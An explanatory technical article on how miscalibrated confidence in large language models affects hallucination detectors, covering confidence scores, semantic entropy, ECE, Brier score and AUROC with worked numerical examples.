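# Miscalibrated confidence in large language models and its effect on output-based hallucination detectors

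## Hallucinations, confidence scores and calibration

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output is fluent whether or not it is true, and researchers call a plausible but false or unsupported statement a hallucination. Many automatic detectors rely on confidence, a number that estimates how likely the model's answer is to be right. They flag answers with low confidence and pass the others. How well this works depends in part on calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers that get 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. If it is right on only 60% of those answers, it is overconfident.

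The words "false or unsupported" cover several kinds of failure. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes statements that contradict or invent facts from statements that ignore the user's instructions, contradict a supplied document or contradict themselves. Most experiments on detectors use short questions with known answers, so a hallucination in them amounts to a wrong answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a narrower class, confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The paper's example is a model that, when asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes gives the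 right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D).

### How a language model assigns probabilities

Software splits text into tokens, often three or four characters long, before a language model processes it. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities sum to 1. A sampling program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the choice is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at lower temperatures it favours the most likely tokens more strongly.

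*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words might carry information about truth. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text often mentioned the player should put most of its probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so whichever one the sampling program picks is probably false of the John Smith in question.

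A language model's token probabilities mean different things before and after post-training. A base model is trained only to predict the next token. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, across a very large body of text, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting probabilities are estimates of how text continues. After a question about the capital of Canada, a base model may produce the answer or another quiz question, since both continuations occur in real text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers train it on examples of good replies and then, often, by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that score well with human raters or automatic graders. A post-trained model still computes a probability for every token, but the later training did not aim to match the frequencies of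 text, so there is less reason to expect these probabilities to behave like frequencies.

### Four confidence scores

A confidence score is any number that researchers treat as the probability that a model's answer is correct. Four scores are common in the literature, and each comes from a different measurement of the same model.

The most direct one is the probability of the answer. Suppose that an answer has n tokens, and write pₜ for the probability of token number t given the question and the tokens before it. Then

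P(answer | question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. The trouble with the raw product is that it shrinks as answers get longer. An answer of six tokens, with the same three probabilities twice over, comes out at 0.13, though no token in it is any less likely. Researchers therefore often use the length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

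length-normalised probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Length normalisation, which takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, gives 0.71 for both answers. Farquhar and colleagues say it has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. The geometric mean is no longer the probability of any event.

The raw product of token probabilities also gives the probability of one wording rather than of the answer it expresses. The probability of "Washington" leaves out whatever the model puts on "George Washington, the first US president", so a confident model can give a low probability to each wording. The score depends on the text before the answer, too. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models on four question sets and computed each answer's length-normalised probability after different prompts. The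 average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

P(True) avoids the problem of wording by turning the matter into a question with two possible replies. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced it at the AI company Anthropic. They first sample an answer from the model. A new prompt then shows the question and the proposed answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and stops just before the choice. The score is the probability that the model puts on the option "True":

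P(True) = P("True" | question, proposed answer)

Implementations differ in the details. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), for instance, adds up the probabilities of several spellings of each word, with and without capitals or a leading space. The content of the prompt matters more. Kadavath and colleagues, who mainly tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters, found that P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no examples. Adding twenty worked examples made it reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least for short answers.

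Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its reply. If the reply includes "80%", the score is 0.8. This method works with any chatbot because it needs no access to token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested several ways to prompt for stated confidence. Some prompts asked for the answer and the probability together, some asked for the probability in a second step, and some asked for several guesses with a probability for each, from which the researchers kept the highest. Others let the model choose a phrase such as "almost certain" or "likely", which the researchers converted to a number using a survey of 123 people. The wording of the answer also affects stated confidence. When Kim and Kang supplied correct answers to trivia questions and let the models write only the probability, the models gave the reference spelling 0.114 more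 confidence on average than another accepted spelling of the same answer.

Agreement among samples uses repetition. The researcher asks the same question M times at a fairly high temperature and counts how many of the M replies give the same answer:

agreement = (number of samples that match the answer) / M

If seven of ten replies to "What is the capital of Canada?" say Ottawa and three say Toronto, the agreement score for Ottawa is 0.7. Tian and colleagues computed agreement from ten samples, using a language model to judge which differently worded replies were equivalent. At temperature 1, the share of Ottawa replies estimates the total probability that the model puts on all the ways of saying "Ottawa". Agreement therefore accounts for probability being split among different wordings, but it requires extra runs. The estimate is rough because ten samples allow only multiples of 0.1, and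 if the true share is 0.7, the measured share will typically miss it by about 0.1. Still, when Tian and colleagues doubled the number of samples to twenty for one model, its calibration did not meaningfully improve.

### Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT

Agreement scores a single answer, while semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures how much all the replies to a question differ in meaning. Computing it takes three steps.

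1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1, and one more at a temperature of 0.1 to stand for the model's best answer.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test as replies to a question about France's capital. Another language model does the judging. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and an answer that fits nowhere starts a group of its own.
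3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

With p(C) for the probability of group C, the formula is

semantic entropy = − Σ p(C) log p(C)

where the sum runs over the groups. In the full version of the method, p(C) comes from the sequence probabilities of the answers in the group, rescaled so that the groups sum to 1. A discrete version needs only the text of the answers and sets p(C) to the group's share of the samples. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

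In the Canadian example, seven answers of "Ottawa" and three of "Toronto" make two groups with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. With base-2 logarithms, which give the result in bits, the entropy is −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7) − (0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits. Ten identical answers make one group with a share of 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the entropy is 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings give 3.32 bits. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model answers Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once, for an entropy of 1.5 bits.

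Semantic entropy is an uncertainty score, so it is high where confidence is low. It is not on a probability scale, so a value of 0.88 cannot be called calibrated or miscalibrated until a further step converts it into a chance of being right. The score also describes the question rather than any one answer. Seven answers of Toronto and three of Ottawa would also give 0.88 bits, and ten answers of Toronto would give 0, so the method cannot catch errors that a model repeats every time.

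The grouping step can also make mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The judge put these in separate groups, so a correct answer looked like a confabulation. The method still did well against the alternatives of its time, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, all with models from 2023, the method averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. The last of these doesn't group answers by meaning, which suggests that the grouping accounts for much of the method's advantage.

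Longer texts need preparation because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. For paragraphs from GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues broke the text into single claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed semantic entropy for those questions.

SelfCheckGPT, from the year before, applies the same idea to passages without asking new questions. It samples more responses to the original prompt (20 in Manakul and colleagues' experiments) and compares each sentence of the first response with all of them. In one version, a language model judges whether each sampled response supports the sentence. The sentence's score is the share of sampled responses that do not support it, so 0 means full support and 1 means none.

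### From a score to a detector

An output-based detector consists of a score and a rule that applies a threshold to it, such as "flag the answer if its confidence is below 0.6" or, with semantic entropy, "flag the answer if the entropy is above 0.5 bits". The same score gives different detectors at different thresholds. With agreement of 0.7, for example, "Ottawa" passes at a threshold of 0.6 but becomes a false alarm at 0.8. The next section explains what makes a good threshold and when a bad one causes a detector's failures.

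Output-based detectors use only a model's token probabilities, its sampled answers or the confidence it states. Internal-state detectors use the hidden activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Typically a researcher collects questions with known answers, records the activations as the model responds, and trains a small classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones. This requires access to the activations, which companies that sell a model over the internet generally do not give. It may also require labelled examples that resemble the questions the detector will be used on. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, such a classifier had an AUROC of 0.850 on trivia questions with the open model LLaMA-3 8B, against 0.799 for semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy did better than a simpler classifier, whose results got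 worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. The two studies used different models and classifiers, so they do not settle which approach is better in general.

Another option is to check the answer against outside sources, for example by searching an encyclopedia for evidence. This check does not depend on the model's confidence, so it can in principle expose a wrong answer that the model gives every time. However, as Manakul and colleagues point out, it can assess a claim only against the knowledge in the database.

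### Measuring calibration

Measuring calibration requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a fraction p of the answers with confidence p are right. Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram, which groups answers into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated score gives points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

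Take an imaginary model that answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

All three points lie below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident throughout. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in which each bin counts in proportion to its size:

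ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in bin i and N is the total. For the table, ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.13.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c of each answer and its outcome z, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

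Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. The two can disagree because the Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, while ECE measures only calibration. If the imaginary model gave every answer a confidence of 0.68, its overall accuracy, its ECE would drop to 0, but its confidence would be useless for finding errors. Its Brier score would barely change, from 0.221 (rounded to 0.22 in the table) to 0.218. If the model instead gave each of its three groups a confidence equal to that group's accuracy (0.50, 0.60 and 0.80), ECE would again be 0, but the Brier score would fall to 0.202.

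ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.6 and another 50 a confidence of 0.8, and 70% of each group are correct. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the gap is 0.1 in both bins, so ECE is 0.1. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so ECE is 0 despite the miscalibration. Very narrow bins can inflate ECE because each may hold few answers. In a bin of ten answers from a perfectly calibrated score of 0.7, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.11, and these gaps do not cancel across bins because ECE counts every gap as positive. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while Kim and Kang used ten bins of equal width.

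In practice, the choice of ECE estimator may matter less than other choices. Kim and Kang measured the gap in ECE between stated confidence and token probability, and how much it changed when they varied one thing at a time. Switching to another estimator changed the gap by 0.005 to 0.027 on average. Changing the prompt before the answer changed it by 0.287, and using a stricter rule for marking answers correct changed it by as much as 0.181.

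Differences in accuracy can also distort comparisons of calibration between models, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. Suppose two models give every answer the same confidence q. A model with accuracy a then has an ECE of |a − q| and a Brier score of q² + a(1 − 2q). With q = 0.9, a model that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33, while a model that is right 80% of the time has 0.10 and 0.17. The more accurate model looks much better calibrated, even though both give every answer the same confidence. Yang and colleagues also compared real small and large models from the same families, and found that adjusting for accuracy reversed the calibration ranking in up to 53% of comparisons, depending on the setting. A low ECE for a large model is therefore weak evidence that its confidence separates its correct answers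 from its incorrect ones.

Finally, calibration is a property of each confidence score, not of the model as a whole, so one of the four scores can be well calibrated while another is not. Tian and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on trivia questions in 2023 and found an ECE of 0.140 for agreement among samples, 0.164 for a version of P(True), and 0.068 for stated confidence. For Anthropic's Claude 1 on science questions, stated confidence was worse calibrated than agreement, with an ECE of 0.265 against 0.216. The direction of the error can also differ. In the study by Kim and Kang, the length-normalised probability was too low after the bare question in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and too high after the original prompt in all 20.

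No confidence score has been consistently best in newer tests. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phi-2 had an ECE of 0.134 on a set of science questions with the length-normalised score, and 0.064 or 0.080 with a True/False check, depending on the prompt. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on 50 very hard science questions. Agreement correlated best with correctness, and stated confidence was best for choosing which answers to keep, but with so few questions all the differences were within the margin of error.

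Developers publish little about the calibration of their newest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports for all nine gave results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none included calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include it, but the evidence since then comes largely from outside researchers, who often study smaller open models because those expose their token probabilities.

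## When miscalibration harms a detector and when it does not

A confidence score can be wrong in size, as when it gives 95% to answers that are right 60% of the time, or in order, as when wrong answers get higher scores than right ones. ECE measures only errors of size, but a detector depends mostly on order because it has to separate the answers to check from the answers to pass. A detector can therefore work well with a badly calibrated score and be useless with a perfectly calibrated one.

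### AUROC

The usual measure of order is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers a detector would pass. The area under it is the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(right answer scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

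Suppose that three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A function g is strictly increasing if g(a) is greater than g(b) whenever a is greater than b. Replacing every score s with g(s) preserves the winner of each pair and every tie, so AUROC does not change. For example, squaring the scores above gives 0.81, 0.64 and 0.36 for the right answers and 0.49 and 0.09 for the wrong ones, and AUROC is still 5/6. As *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out, the same holds for temperature scaling, a common repair for overconfidence, when it stretches or shrinks a single score by one fixed rule.

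This makes AUROC suitable for scores that have no natural probability scale, such as semantic entropy. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses it, because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. Papers use the word "calibration" differently. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) call good ordering "relative calibration" and the match between confidence and accuracy "absolute calibration". A claim that a training method damages calibration may therefore be only about ordering.

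### A threshold from the costs of checking and missing

Suppose that checking an answer costs k, that a check always exposes an error, and that an error nobody checks costs C. Let c be the chance that the answer is right. Flagging the answer costs k either way. Passing it costs C with probability 1 − c, which is (1 − c) × C on average. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

k < (1 − c) × C, or equivalently c < 1 − k/C

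If a missed error is 5 times as bad as having to run a check, the threshold is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.99.

The rule requires the true chance that the answer is right, but a detector has only a score. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) illustrate how poor a substitute stated confidence can be. They let five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family either answer a question or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the chance of being right is c, answering earns c − 2(1 − c) = 3c − 2 points on average, so a model should pass only if c is below 2/3. When the researchers instead asked for confidence as a percentage, the models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. Yet they passed on 26.8% of those same questions,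 although an answer with a real 90% chance of being right would earn 0.7 points on average.

### Scores that are too high everywhere

This hypothetical example shows how overconfidence affects the cost rule. A model answers 300 questions in three groups of 100. For each group, the table gives a calibrated score, equal to the group's accuracy, and an inflated score.

| Accuracy | Right | Wrong | Honest score | Inflated score |
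|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 30 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.8, the detector flags the 200 answers in the two less accurate groups and catches 110 of the 120 errors. At a cost of 1 per check and 5 per missed error, the total is 250. With inflated scores, every answer is above 0.8, so the detector flags nothing and misses all 120 errors, for a total of 600. Checking all 300 answers without a detector would have cost 300.

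AUROC is the same for both sets of scores. The 180 right and 120 wrong answers make 21,600 right-wrong pairs. The right answer scores higher in 14,100 of them, and 5,400 are ties, which count half, so AUROC is (14,100 + 2,700) / 21,600 = 0.78. Because the inflation kept the scores in the same order, moving the threshold to 0.97 makes the detector flag the two less accurate groups again and returns the cost to 250, even though the inflated scores have an ECE of 0.35.

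To find the new threshold, a developer can mark a sample of answers as right or wrong and choose the threshold with the lowest loss on that sample. This labelling is unnecessary if the aim is only to check as many answers as the staff have time for, because flagging the least confident 10%, for example, selects the same answers before and after any strictly increasing rescaling of the confidence scores.

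Overconfidence can also make scores cluster so tightly that it is hard to choose a threshold. The system in *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) answers a trivia question, asks the model whether the answer is correct, and looks up documents if the probability of "Yes" is below a threshold. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model that had gone through reinforcement learning, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because most scores were near 0 or 1. After further training on examples of correct output, the same change in threshold raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

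Inflation is worse for a detector when it makes different scores identical, because it is then no longer strictly increasing. If a model writes "95%" for all three groups in the example, AUROC falls to 0.5 and no threshold can separate the groups. Stated confidence is especially prone to this because models tend to use a few round numbers.

### Distortion that differs between subjects

Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 medical questions. It is right on 90% of the history questions and 50% of the medical ones. Calibrated scores of 0.90 and 0.50 would give an AUROC of 0.74 and lead the detector to flag the medical answers. But the model is slightly underconfident about history, where its score is 0.85, and very overconfident about medicine, where its score is 0.95. AUROC falls to 0.26, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

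The costs, again with 1 for a check and 5 for a missed error, depend on which answers the detector flags:

| Flagged answers | Checks | Missed errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 300 |
| History only | 100 | 50 | 350 |
| All | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Medicine only | 100 | 10 | 150 |

The best option is to flag only the medical answers, but no threshold on the distorted scores does this. A threshold of 0.8 flags nothing, 0.9 flags the history answers, and any threshold above 0.95 flags every answer. With one threshold, the developer's best choice is to check every answer, which makes the detector pointless. Yet ECE is 0.25 here, lower than the 0.35 for the inflated scores, where changing the threshold fixed the problem.

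The two examples differ in whether the distortion is the same for all answers. If a single strictly increasing function turns calibrated scores into reported ones, the order of the answers stays the same. Ranking gets worse when the distortion differs between kinds of question and gives an answer that is less likely to be right a higher score than one that is more likely to be right. Differences that preserve the order do not affect the ranking. For example, a medical score of 0.80 would still be far too high, but AUROC would stay at 0.74 because the score would remain below the history score of 0.85.

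A developer who knows the subject of each question can set a separate threshold for each subject, or use a method such as multicalibration, which corrects scores for many overlapping groups of questions. A correction based only on the score is less dependable. It could work in this example because a score of 0.85 always comes from a history question and a score of 0.95 always comes from a medicine question. If the model gave 0.90 to both, this correction would have to treat them the same way.

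In practice, confidence scores behave differently across subjects. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten ways of scoring confidence on 347,496 answers, with their reasoning, from six open reasoning models. Accuracy tended to rise with confidence on two broad sets of reasoning questions, but for nearly all the methods it barely rose on a set of medical exam questions. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 models on a multiple-choice test and found that uncertainty estimates were more reliable in subjects that call for reasoning, such as mathematics, than in those that depend more on knowledge, such as law and history. Both findings make it unlikely that confidence is distorted in the same way for all questions, though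 neither shows how often the differences change the ranking of answers from different subjects.

The same problem arises when conditions change after a developer has set the threshold. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with a threshold chosen so that each model would answer 90% of the time on clean images. The smaller model was right on 98% of the clean images it answered. On images with strong glare, it still answered 65% but was right on only 82% of those. The larger model answered only 44% of the glare images and made no errors on those. Under glare, the threshold was too lenient for the smaller model and probably stricter than necessary for the larger one.

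### Calibrated scores that cannot find errors

Giving every answer a confidence score equal to the average accuracy reduces ECE to zero, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn and as the constant score of 0.68 showed earlier. In the history and medicine example, that constant would be 0.70. AUROC would then be 0.5, and the detector could flag either every answer or none.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, exposes the trick because it splits into three parts:

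Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with the same score, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is high when different scores go with different accuracies and zero when every answer has the same score. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. In the example with three groups, the honest scores have a reliability of 0, a resolution of 0.06 and an uncertainty of 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.18. Inflating the scores raises reliability to 0.16 and leaves resolution at 0.06.

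Ghosh and colleagues used this split to compare stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on 842 questions. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, but agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032, and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The models answered only 28% of these questions correctly, and adjusted stated confidence stayed close to that average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never exceeded 0.50.

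*Bigger or Cheaper?* reports a starker contrast. For one vision-language model, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56, while a confidence score taken from inside the model had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.95 on the same answers. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes two scores that look alike in a reliability diagram but have AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.92. Because that model was right on 99% of the images, any score that stayed near 1 would look calibrated, and the AUROCs are based on few errors.

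Deliberate calibration can also improve a score's measured performance without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, calibrated several detection scores for trivia answers from the small open model Mistral 7B. One score came from asking a model whether the answer contradicted itself. Calibration improved its Brier score from 0.644 to 0.213 and the share of answers it classified correctly from 34% to 69%. But about 69% of the answers were right, so a detector that passed every answer would have classified about as many correctly, and a constant score of 0.69 would have had a Brier score of 0.214. For P(True), which did carry useful information, calibration improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.182 and left the share of answers classified correctly at 75%.

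A calibrated score with a high AUROC may still fail to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. Every answer to an easy question gets a score of 0.95, and every answer to a hard one gets 0.05. With equal numbers of each, ECE is 0 and AUROC is 0.95. A detector that flags answers to hard questions would work very well. But the score would not help a system pick the best of several sampled answers to one question, because they would all have the same score.

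The same paper reports this gap in nine open models. The best-calibrated method asked the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1 and had an ECE of 0.005 after temperature scaling. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it favoured the right one only 52.2% of the time. P(True) had a higher ECE, 0.030, but favoured the right answer 62.3% of the time.

### ECE and AUROC side by side

Calibration and ranking sometimes improve together. Tao and colleagues found that larger models tended to be better at both, although good calibration did not guarantee good ranking. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report a persistent trade-off between the two, but their figures support it only weakly. The method with the best AUROC, a classifier that reads the text of the reasoning, scored 0.672 with an ECE of 0.160. A variant of it had the best ECE, 0.148, and almost the same AUROC, 0.670. Calibration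 and ranking diverge more clearly in two lower-ranked methods. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.279 and an AUROC of 0.603, while a classifier trained on hidden activations had a better ECE, 0.197, but almost the same AUROC, 0.598.

Xie and colleagues measured both quantities for Qwen3-4B before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Across seven tasks, average ECE improved from 0.163 to 0.117 while average AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.785. The results for two of the tasks show how different the pattern can be:

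| Task | Version | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Original | 0.255 | 0.829 |
| Trivia | After DPO | 0.172 | 0.851 |
| School mathematics | Original | 0.069 | 0.773 |
| School mathematics | After DPO | 0.047 | 0.629 |

After DPO, ECE improved on both trivia and mathematics, but the ability to find errors, measured by AUROC, improved only on trivia and fell sharply on mathematics. Even before DPO, the model had lower ECE on mathematics but higher AUROC on trivia, so judging by ECE alone would have wrongly suggested that a detector would work better on mathematics. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop in ECE to higher accuracy, not to more informative confidence.

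AUROC has limits of its own, since it averages over all thresholds and a detector uses only one. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reach an error rate of 5% among the answers it gave, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. In the example with three groups, the detector likewise flags 90 of the 180 right answers in order to catch 110 errors. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting how many right answers are kept at each error rate, instead of using ECE or AUROC.

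Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue the opposite, that AUROC is less useful than calibration for deployed systems because it ignores whether confidence matches accuracy. They are right for a user who reads "90% sure", or for a developer who has no labelled answers and must set a threshold directly from the cost rule. But confidence can match accuracy on average and still not separate right answers from wrong ones, so evaluating a detector also requires evidence that it ranks answers well.

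### From miscalibration to detector failure

Discussions of hallucination often move directly from miscalibration to the failure of detectors. Valentin and colleagues write that methods based on repeated sampling assume a calibrated model and so cannot detect cases where the model is confident and wrong. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that entropy misses confident errors and that ECE addresses this blind spot. Written out, the common argument has three premises:

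1. Output-based detectors flag answers with low confidence.
2. Language models are miscalibrated, usually because their confidence is too high.
3. A detector can find errors only if confidence matches accuracy.

Output-based detectors would fail if all three claims were true, but the claim that a detector needs confidence to match accuracy is false. The inflated scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 never match accuracy, yet a detector that uses them with a threshold of 0.97 finds as many errors as one that uses calibrated scores. Of the other two claims, the one about how detectors work is true by definition, and many experiments find overconfidence, although the result depends on the score and the prompt. Overconfidence alone shows only that a threshold may fail if it was chosen on the assumption that scores are calibrated.

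A detector needs wrong answers to score lower than right ones. Miscalibration therefore makes a detector fail only when wrong answers often score as high as right ones. ECE cannot show whether this happens, but AUROC can, as can a direct count of the errors above the threshold. AUROC usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85, which suggests that a substantial share of errors, but not most, score as high as right answers. Detectors would then miss many errors but still be useful.

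Even perfect calibration would not remove confident errors. In the example with three groups, the calibrated scores still let ten errors through, all with a confidence of 0.90, because one in ten answers with that score is wrong. ECE cannot identify these errors either, because it is an average that a researcher computes after marking the answers. It can show that too many answers with 95% confidence are wrong, but not which ones.

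## Why next-token training tends to calibrate a base model

Overconfidence is common in post-trained models, but base models are often well calibrated, at least when the confidence score comes from their probabilities rather than a number they write. This is probably because next-token training minimises a loss that penalises miscalibration.

### Log loss and proper scoring rules

At each position in the training text, the training program computes the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Training lowers the average loss.

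Take a simple case with two possible outcomes. The first one happens with frequency p, and the model gives it probability v. Then

expected log loss = −p log v − (1 − p) log(1 − v)

If a model gives 70% probability to outcomes that happen 60% of the time, its expected loss is 0.696. Giving them 60% would lower the loss to 0.673. No other value does better, because if v is the model's probability and p is the actual frequency, the slope of the loss, −p/v + (1 − p)/(1 − v), is zero only at v = p.

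A loss is a proper scoring rule if predicting the true frequency always gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. Absolute error, the distance between the prediction and the outcome, is not proper. If an event happens 60% of the time, the expected absolute error is 0.48 for a prediction of 60%, 0.46 for 70% and 0.40 for 100%, so training on absolute error would push a model towards complete certainty.

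### Calibration as the absence of easy gains

A proper scoring rule does not guarantee calibration by itself. The true probabilities have the lowest loss, but training can only choose among the predictors that a model can express. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which this restriction prevents calibration. Two classes of equal size lie on a line, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, a point is equally likely to belong to either class. Logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve by minimising log loss, gives probabilities that rise steadily across this interval, so almost all of them are wrong. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher.

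Calibration requires much less than predicting the true probabilities, though. Relabelling a predictor's scores means replacing every instance of one score with another, such as changing every 0.7 to 0.6, without looking at the individual cases. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling lowers its expected loss. This is because the expected loss on cases that share a score is lowest only when the score equals the fraction of those cases that are positive. A predictor can therefore be calibrated while its loss is still far from the minimum.

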